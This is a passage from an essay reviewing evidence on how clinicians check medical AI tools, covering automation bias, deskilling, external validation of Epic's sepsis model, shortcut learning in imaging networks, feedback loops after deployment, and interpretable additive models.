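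The most reassuring result comes from dermatology. Xu and colleagues gave an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions to nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary by the lead author's department, reports that the doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students were more likely to defer to it, and members of the public did much worse. Doctors can therefore resist bad advice in at least some tasks, but the same study found that they resisted it less when they saw the AI's answer first.

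### Ignoring good advice

A doctor who never follows the AI will catch all of its mistakes that she would not have made herself, but she will get no benefit from it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found something close to this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In their trial, as summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour, half of them with a language model and half with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who used it had access to better answers than their own but mostly did not benefit from them.

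Radiologists did little better with a different kind of AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read old chest X-rays with and without AI, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI gave a probability for each disease. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet on average seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate. (Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five chest specialists, since many of these conditions have no definitive test.)

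The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions when they could see them, but the benefits and harms roughly cancelled out. The predictions helped when they gave a disease a very low probability and hurt when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, and hurt those who were already confident, usually correctly, that the patient was healthy.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. Their model is

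log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × (log strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before).

A perfect reasoner would have b and d equal to 1 and would count only the evidence from the AI that she didn't already have. The radiologists' d was close to 1 but their b was smaller, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its opinion as independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray.

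For example, suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 2, or 33%. The AI responds to the same shadow, and its output taken alone would triple the odds. Because she has already counted the shadow, the output should multiply her odds by only 1.2, which gives 37.5%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she reaches 60% and reports a disease that is probably absent. If she also gives it half the proper weight (b = 0.5), she reaches about 46%. The two mistakes partly offset each other here, but she would make better use of the AI if she made neither. Giving the AI too little weight would never, on its own, make her decisions worse than having no AI, but double counting can.

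This does not necessarily contradict the experiments in which radiologists followed wrong advice too readily, because the tasks were different. Dratsch's radiologists saw a definite category, while Agarwal's saw probabilities and had studied 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand. A doctor can also give the AI too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by a medium to large margin (a standardised effect of 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (−0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

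Two of the experiments they describe show the difference well. The AI was right 73% of the time in both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a more accurate AI could make doctors' checks less useful, because fewer doctors would outperform it. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and varied widely, so the averages may not hold for any particular clinic or for current systems.

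### Pooling opinions by algorithm

In these studies the doctor decides how much to trust the AI. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), the study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that Berz cites, an algorithm made that decision. Doctors and five language models diagnosed 2,133 written cases separately, and the algorithm combined their lists. A diagnosis scored one point for first place on a list, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. The algorithm gave more weight to more accurate sources. If a doctor lists pneumonia and then a clot, and an equally weighted model lists a clot and then heart failure, the clot ranks first with 1.5 points.

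Four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor, but one doctor combined with one model still did better than either alone because doctors and models made different mistakes. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor listed it 30% to 38% of the time. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they rarely chose the same wrong answer, whereas two models often did. A second model is therefore a worse substitute for a doctor's opinion than its accuracy suggests.

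The study provides good evidence that doctors have knowledge that the models lack, but no doctor in it saw a model's answer, so it provides no evidence that doctors would use that knowledge to correct one. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains from adding doctors as an upper bound, since the platform's editors may have left out very easy and very difficult cases. The gain was also smallest for the best model, and all five models are now old.

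### Disagreement in a working hospital

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at an American academic health system that introduced software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's all-clears and 84% of its flags. They rejected 30% of flags in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rejection rate levelled off.

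The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave both explanations open, and the rejection rate alone can't distinguish between them without the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were false. If 12% of the flags were false, the radiologists may have started out too suspicious and learned to reject the right ones. If 30% were false, they were accepting at least 18 false flags in every 100 flags by the second year. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the software arrived, which is evidence against a disaster, but a modest number of extra mistakes could easily have gone unnoticed in those rates.

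Follow-up scans offer only limited help in judging whether the radiologist or the software was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software did not flag, both found no clot on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Fewer than 4% of patients had a follow-up scan.

Even after years of using the software, some of the radiologists rejected half of its flags and others accepted nearly all of them. The chance that a radiologist would catch a patient's false flag therefore depended heavily on who was on duty.

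### Does using AI erode the skill needed to check it?

To check the AI, clinicians must be able to do the task without it. A study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Sánchez also reviews, raised the possibility that doctors lose this ability. Four Polish centres had introduced AI to help find polyps, which are growths in the bowel. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

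The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the fall. The doctors examined different patients in the two periods, and anything else that changed, such as their workload, could have affected how many adenomas they found. Loss of skill is still a plausible explanation. Earlier research found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI marks polyps, which could become a habit.

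Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
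|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The Norwegian study only partly contradicts the Polish one. Experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish fall is equivalent to a ratio of about 0.73, just outside that range, so the Norwegian data are evidence against a loss that large but not against a smaller one. The studies also measured different situations, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear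 once doctors stop using AI. If so, it could still persist in a hospital that keeps using AI. The experienced Norwegians may also not have relied on AI enough to lose any skill, since it never helped them find more polyps.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found that their detection rates without it did not decline. Pedersen's team points out that doctors may improve over that long anyway, which could hide some loss of skill. Of the three studies, all in colonoscopy, one suggests that AI erodes skill, and the other two did not confirm it. None tested whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's errors.

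### What makes a mistake easier to catch

The most practical safeguard is probably for the doctor to form an opinion before she sees the AI's. Columbia DBMI reports that in Xu's dermatology experiment, doctors who saw the AI's answer first deferred to it more. (An unaided first reading also made mock jurors more lenient.) Hospital software often shows the AI's answer first. The clot detector in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study put an orange alert and a preview of the suspicious area in the radiologist's queue before she had opened the scan.

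Reading the images before seeing the AI's output does not prevent every error. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence, they did so mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. An AI system that makes the same mistake as a doctor can therefore make her more confident in it.

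Experience helped in most of these studies, but knowing the limits of one's own ability may matter more. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from Agarwal's 227 radiologists and found that the less accurate ones gained more from AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more. The difference was only about half a percentage point for each standard deviation, and accuracy across all the radiologists rose only from 90.1% to 90.6%, so choosing radiologists for their self-knowledge would not improve the results much.

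Extra time alone seems unlikely to be enough. Qazi's doctors had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed bad advice, while Agarwal's radiologists spent less than three minutes on each patient. The difficulty of checking the advice probably matters more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that people defer more as checking gets harder. This suggests that a heavy workload would make automation bias worse, but the hospital evidence can't confirm it. Goldsmith-Pinkham's radiologists rejected fewer flags while the number of these scans each read nearly doubled, but they were also gaining experience with the software.

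Rare mistakes are also hard to catch because it is difficult to stay alert for something that almost never happens. Dratsch's team made 30% of their later suggestions wrong, and Qazi's team put errors in half of the cases, but in the earlier example of a disease that affects 1% of patients, a doctor would check about 900 correct all-clears for each wrong one. Most of the same tool's flags are false, so she gets used to dismissing them and may dismiss a true one, as radiologists could easily have done with the older mammography software.

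Doctors might get better at catching the AI's mistakes if they found out when it had been wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind Vaccaro's results and found tentative evidence that people and AI worked better together in studies where participants learned the correct answers. Many clinics can't give doctors this feedback quickly, because a cancer that screening missed may not appear for a year or two.

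In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. If the light accounted for most of the improvement, doctors did better partly because other AI systems flagged the errors for them. Explanations are another popular remedy, but they did not protect clinicians from deliberately biased models in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

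### When a human check adds safety

Doctors with AI usually do better than doctors without it, which is a good reason to give them the tool. Whether the doctor makes the AI safer is a separate matter. She improves on its accuracy only if she corrects more of its mistakes than she adds:

(1 − a) × c > a × (1 − k).

If the AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor's review improves on its accuracy only if the share of its mistakes she catches is more than nine times the share of its correct answers she rejects. If the AI is right 99% of the time, that ratio must exceed 99. A doctor who catches half of that AI's mistakes would have to reject fewer than about one in 200 of its correct answers. Few of the doctors in these experiments came close to that.

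The formula counts all mistakes as equally harmful, which is sometimes unfair to the doctor. If she wrongly overrides an all-clear, the patient may only need another scan, but if she wrongly overrides a flag for a brain bleed, the patient may receive t-PA. A doctor who often makes the first mistake but rarely the second could reduce harm even while lowering overall accuracy.

A clinician's check is most likely to help when she knows something the AI doesn't. In Agarwal's experiment, radiologists were more accurate when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. But a doctor who sees only the same image as a more accurate system has little to add, even if a rule requires her to review every scan, as NICE's does for stroke software.

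Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to use AI better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its prediction. The AI would handle the cases in which it is confident, and radiologists would read many of the uncertain ones unaided. Advisory software usually shows radiologists a prediction for every scan instead, including the scans where it is most likely to mislead them.

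## What can a clinician check without knowing how the algorithm works?

An AI's mistakes are easier to catch when the clinician can look at the evidence herself. If software draws a box around a suspected wrist fracture, a radiologist can look inside the box and decide whether the bone is broken without knowing anything about neural networks. A doctor who sees a sepsis score of 14 out of 100 has nothing comparable to look at.

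### Marked findings, later tests and risk scores

| Output | What the clinician can check at once | What may settle it later | What she will rarely learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box around a fracture | Whether the bone looks broken there | A CT scan or another X-ray | Whether she and the software both missed a second fracture |
| A suspicious area on a mammogram | Whether the area looks abnormal | A biopsy | Which of the women with an all-clear had cancer |
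| A warning of sepsis | The patient's pulse, temperature and blood tests | The course of the illness | What would have happened without treatment |
| A five-year cancer risk of 2% | Whether details such as the woman's age are correct | Nothing, for one woman | Whether 2% was the right figure |

Software can produce outputs from different rows using the same image. It can mark a spot on a mammogram or use the whole mammogram to estimate the woman's future risk, perhaps from a pattern that no radiologist would recognise.

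Whether a clinician can check an AI system's output also depends on who the clinician is. An ophthalmologist can check a system's reading of a retinal photograph, but the family doctors for whom companies designed these systems usually can't.

Flags are easier to check than all-clears. A radiologist can check a fracture flag by looking at one spot, but to check an all-clear she has to read the whole image as carefully as she would without the software. A later test can settle many doubtful cases, though sometimes too late. In the stroke case, another scan would have revealed the bleed only after the t-PA had made it worse.

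Doctors can check whether a risk score is right only by looking at outcomes in a group of patients, because one patient's outcome isn't enough to tell. If a model gives 1,000 women a five-year risk of 2%, about 20 of them should develop cancer in that time. If 60 do, the model is badly wrong.

### Why personal experience is weak evidence

A doctor who has used a tool for years may feel that she knows how good it is, even if she has seen too few patients with the disease to tell. Suppose 1% of her patients have it, or about ten of her first 1,000. On average, the tool would miss one of those ten if its sensitivity were 90%, as the manufacturer reports, and two if its sensitivity at her clinic were 80%.

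Chance easily hides a difference that small. With ten diseased patients, a tool with 80% sensitivity will miss one or none of them 38% of the time, and a tool with 90% sensitivity will miss two or more 26% of the time. To tell the two apart reliably, she would need about this many patients with the disease:

(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 85.

The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly judging a good tool to be bad to 5% (in a two-sided test), and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a bad one. At 1% prevalence, she needs about 8,500 patients to find 85 with the disease. If she uses the tool on 2,000 patients a year, that will take more than four years, and she will have to find out what happened to every patient, including the 7,600 or so whom the tool cleared. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, she would need only about 425 patients.

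She will learn about false alarms much sooner. At the false-positive rate of 9% used earlier, about nine in ten flags will be wrong, and follow-up tests will reveal most of these errors within weeks. She will therefore come to distrust the flags long before she learns anything useful about the all-clears.

Berz distinguishes the risk that the AI is wrong from the risk that relying on it makes care worse than if the doctor had used her own judgement. Experience is an even poorer guide to the second risk, because the doctor would also need to know what she would have decided without the tool. She usually has no record of that unless she writes down her opinion before seeing the tool's advice.

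### Outside tests of Epic's sepsis model

Researchers with data on enough patients can learn a lot about a tool without knowing how it works. One example is a model for predicting sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs and contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour.

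In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis alert model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About 88% of its flags were wrong. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis that doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics, so staff would have had to investigate about 38 flags to find each such patient.

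The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three outside studies and got 0.65. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers attributes the gap to Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis, which he considers imprecise. The reliability of a validation study depends on how accurately it identifies who was ill.

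Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked whether the model was telling doctors anything they didn't know. They took 77,582 hospital stays and gradually removed the scores that came too late to be useful:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
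| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before doctors ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so a flag that came before doctors had acted was about as likely to be right as picking a patient at random. Some decline is expected, because any model has less data early in a hospital stay. But University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the team suspected the model was picking up signs in the records that doctors already suspected sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics or a blood culture probably already thinks the patient has a serious infection.

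The team inferred this from the timing of the scores. Someone who could read the formula might have suspected it immediately, because antibiotics were among the inputs. The model was opaque because Epic treated it as proprietary, not because it was complex. It was a form of logistic regression, which combines weighted inputs and is simple enough for a specialist to read.

Epic released a rebuilt version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, it uses an international consensus definition of sepsis that Epic said did not exist when it developed the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It did better than the original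 at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. Its performance fell only slightly when the study counted just the scores from before doctors had acted.

The new model still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would occur within the next 12 hours. The main accuracy figure also excludes patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

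Outside testing showed that the model performed poorly, and a better one followed, which is roughly how validation should work. But in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the original model.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also do well in a test by learning a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from the National Institutes of Health. A network could therefore do well by recognising the hospital and guessing accordingly.

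A rule that ranked X-rays only by hospital scored an AUROC of 0.861. Networks could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system in Indiana. The Indiana score is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

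Zech's team then deliberately varied the hospitals' pneumonia rates. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its home data. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the network improved on its home data but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that it was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

A careful check of the network's outputs could have revealed the problem without data from a third hospital. The same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on those from the National Institutes of Health. These sharp drops from the combined score suggest that much of it came from telling the hospitals apart.

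Testing at a new hospital won't expose every shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors, using X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. Heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect the output highlighted the letters that technicians place on X-rays to mark left and right.

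To confirm this, the researchers swapped the letters between infected and uninfected patients' X-rays. The predicted odds of COVID-19 changed much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. They also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and position at new hospitals. If men were more likely to be infected at both the old and new hospitals, a network that relied partly on sex would pass an external test. It might fail at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

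More recent work suggests that the problem persists. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues hid the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays, and networks trained on a large Spanish collection still did better than chance. This shows that the networks can use other information, though it doesn't prove that they ignore the lungs when the lungs are visible. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists further cases, including one in which the identity of the scanner perfectly predicted hip-fracture labels. It warns that shortcuts in large pre-trained models can spread to the many products built on them.

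One of its examples resembles Epic's model. Some software for detecting a collapsed lung relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Such software would look accurate in a test that included many treated patients, but it would be least reliable before treatment, when doctors most need the warning.

A model can also be accurate at predicting the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. It predicted each patient's future health-care costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

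Suppose two patients have equally severe heart failure, but the health system spends $12,000 a year on the first and $7,000 on the second, because the second finds it harder to see a doctor. An algorithm that uses predicted cost to measure health will rank the second patient as healthier, even if it predicts both costs perfectly. Testing its predictions against actual costs would not reveal the problem. The researchers found the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with other measures of illness. Tech for Humanity Lab's *Addressing Bias in AI Healthcare* cites the study as evidence that choosing a fairer measure can correct such disparities.

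A doctor treating one of these patients might have thought that the score looked low, but she would have needed to see scores for many patients of both races to notice a pattern. Knowing that the algorithm was designed to predict cost would have given her a reason to look for one.

### How using a tool spoils the evidence about it

Even a hospital with plenty of patients can struggle to test a tool that its doctors already use, because the tool changes what happens to patients and what goes into their records. For example, if an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event, the alert looks like a false alarm.

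Suppose that 60 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless doctors act. A tool flags 100 patients, including 50 of the 60, and treatment saves 30 of those 50. The hospital's records will then show that 30 patients deteriorated, 20 of whom the tool had flagged:

| | True performance | Performance in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50 of 60 (83%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Flags that were right | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

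The tool looks less accurate when the treatment works better. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect and warned that it might lead a hospital to abandon an effective model. They propose a correction that estimates how many events the tool prevented. In this example, adding the 30 prevented events to the 20 recorded ones restores the correct figure of 50 in 100. Nobody observes the 30 prevented events, so the hospital has to estimate them from how well the treatment works in similar patients. That estimate relies on an assumption the hospital can't test, that it has accounted for every important difference between patients who got the treatment and those who didn't.

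A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts survival for patients with severe lung failure. Doctors offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient a 9% chance, so he doesn't get ECMO and dies. After more such deaths, the hospital retrains the model on its new records, and the estimate for similar patients falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved enough in the meantime to save some of them, but the records contain no evidence of that.

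Accuracy in use is poor evidence of whether a tool that guides treatment is helping. A check of this model's accuracy would still reassure a clinician, because the patients it predicted would die did die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can remain accurate after deployment while harming patients, and that if it becomes worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, that can be a sign of benefit.

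With diagnostic tools, a more common problem is that patients with negative results get no further tests. If a tool with a sensitivity of 80% is used on 100 people with the disease, it finds 80 and misses 20. If the hospital learns of only half the missed cases, it will calculate a sensitivity of 80 out of 90, or 89%, and the tool will appear to match a manufacturer's figure of 90%. Wong and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their study. They counted sepsis only when doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so they could not count patients whose sepsis nobody recognised.

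The AI can also influence the diagnoses that researchers later treat as correct. If a radiologist accepts a false flag for a blood clot, her report will say the patient had a clot, and a study that relies on her report will count the flag as correct. In the hospital that Goldsmith-Pinkham's team studied, radiologists accepted 88% of flags by the second year. A study that relied on their reports would count those 88% as correct, whatever the scans showed.

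The same reports may then train the next model. In a simulation covering 130,000 intensive-care admissions, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, examined three ways in which one model's use can damage later predictions. They held sensitivity at 90% for the first two:

| Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | 9% to 39% of specificity |
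| A hospital builds a model that predicts death after using one that predicts kidney injury | 8% to 15% of specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at the same time | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

The losses depended on how often the simulated doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked, and a real hospital rarely knows either in advance. The retraining result is probably the most worrying, since retraining is the usual remedy when a model's performance declines. In Eskenazi's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions have affected. Developers could then exclude those patients from training data or adjust for the model's influence.

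Scotland has faced the second scenario. Its health service gives family doctors a score for each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024) notes that doctors could already see the old score while researchers were developing its replacement. If doctors had used the old score to keep some high-risk patients out of hospital, the new model could have underestimated the risk for such patients, and doctors relying on it might have stopped giving them the extra care that was protecting them.

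Hospitals could get cleaner evidence by hiding the tool's output for randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes ethically harder once the tool is part of the standard of care, because those patients may get worse treatment. Similarly, Wong's team would have preferred to run both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. Wide use also made England's stroke software harder to test.

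For image-reading tools, *Medical machine learning operations* (2025) suggests a less drastic option, which is to have people label a small random sample of cases. This works well for common conditions, but a rare disease requires a large sample. In the earlier example with 1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, 500 randomly chosen all-clears would have a less than even chance of containing at least one missed case.

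### When the model changes

A clinician's experience with a tool and a hospital's test results apply to a particular version of it. If the manufacturer updates the model without telling anyone, that experience and those results may no longer be a good guide. The doctor who spent four years collecting cases from 8,500 patients would have to start again but wouldn't know she had to. This is a particular risk with language-model assistants that run on a company's servers, because the company can replace the model without changing what the doctor sees on screen.

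An update can also change what a score means. Michigan's alert threshold for Epic's original model was 6. With the new version, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A patient with a score of 20 would be above the threshold at Michigan and below it at the other three. Each site had tuned the model to its own patients, so doctors at different sites were using different models even though the product was the same.

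Doctors sometimes receive a slightly different model from the one researchers tested. The Scottish score's developers trained their model in a secure computing environment and couldn't remove it, because it might have revealed information about patients. Scotland's public health agency had to retrain it elsewhere, with different software and a different split of the data. The developers then compared the two versions' accuracy and calibration. That comparison would probably reveal a large difference, but might not reveal one confined to a small group of patients.

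Balcarcel and colleagues note that medical-device regulation has traditionally been designed for fixed products and that there is little guidance on how to update models safely. Hospitals can protect themselves to some extent by recording the version number with every output. They can also keep a set of old scans with confirmed diagnoses and test each new version on it before doctors see the results. The set can be small because the hospital can choose patients who had the disease. About 85 of them would usually be enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, whereas the doctor would need 8,500 ordinary patients.

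### What opacity prevents, and who else could check

People can count an opaque model's errors, compare them between groups of patients and experiment on its behaviour. DeGrave and colleagues could change an X-ray and see what happened to their networks' output, even though they could not read the networks' reasoning. Berz cites research in which hospital prediction models did poorly in stress tests and when patients had abnormal vital signs.

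Opacity does prevent clinicians from tracing a particular result back to its cause. A doctor looking at a flagged X-ray can't tell whether the flag came from the patient's lung or from a letter in the corner. If she disagrees with a risk score, she can't tell whether it reflects something she missed or an error in how the model handled facts she already knows. Opacity also makes it hard to predict which patients a model will fail on, because testers have to think of a possible weakness before they can look for it, and nobody can be sure they have thought of them all.

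Several of the other problems would remain even if every model were a published points score. The doctor would still see too few patients to measure a model's sensitivity, and successful treatment would still make its alerts look false. Many warnings also don't require a readable model. The algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied predicted cost, Epic's original model used antibiotics as an input, and the COVID-19 networks were trained on data that drew infected and uninfected patients from different sources. A company could disclose each of these facts in a sentence, even for the most complex neural network.

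A hospital is much better placed than a doctor to do most of this checking. If it runs a tool on 50,000 patients a year, it will have 8,500 patients in about two months, though it may then have to wait for follow-up. Wong and colleagues recommend that each health system test Epic's model on its own patients, and note that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without doing so. Smaller hospitals could pool their results, but the pooled figure may not apply to any one of them, because results differed noticeably among the four systems in Wong's study. Tests for shortcuts require specialists who can alter images and run them through the model thousands of times. Manufacturers, regulators and university researchers can do that if they have access to the software, but most hospitals probably can't.

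A clinician can still do some checks better than anyone else. She can look at the spot the software marked, and she can notice when a patient is unlike those the tool was designed for, as the doctors in the HeartWise case arguably should have done with a 29-year-old. She can also report cases in which a later test or the course of an illness contradicted the AI. One report proves very little, but a hospital with 50 reports can look for what the patients had in common.

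## Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

A hospital would have little reason to accept an opaque model if a readable one were just as accurate. Many people assume that a readable model has to be less accurate. In a famous case from the mid-1990s, a team working on pneumonia believed it had to choose between accuracy and readability, and it chose the readable but less accurate model.

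*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method in the project, which produced readable if-then rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent them home without the care that had kept them alive.

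The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The team knew how to correct it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and so looked safe to send home. The team instead used logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but which they could correct by changing one weight.

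### One curve for each input

Caruana's team returned to the problem with generalised additive models (GAMs). A GAM learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Here p is the predicted chance of death, b is a baseline, and each f is the curve for one input, such as age or temperature. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A doctor can read the curves one at a time, because a given age contributes the same amount whatever the patient's temperature. The team also used a version called GA2M, which adds terms for a few pairs of inputs, each shown as a heat map.

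Suppose the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the chance to about 14%. If asthma subtracted 0.3 (an invented figure), an 86-year-old with asthma would have a predicted chance of 10%. A doctor who saw that the asthma term was negative could change it to +0.3, which would raise the prediction for this patient to 18%.

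The new model did learn to associate asthma with lower risk, and its curves showed other suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective, perhaps because these patients got care sooner. The dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever compiled it had entered every normal rate as zero, so the heart rate curve was flat in that range.

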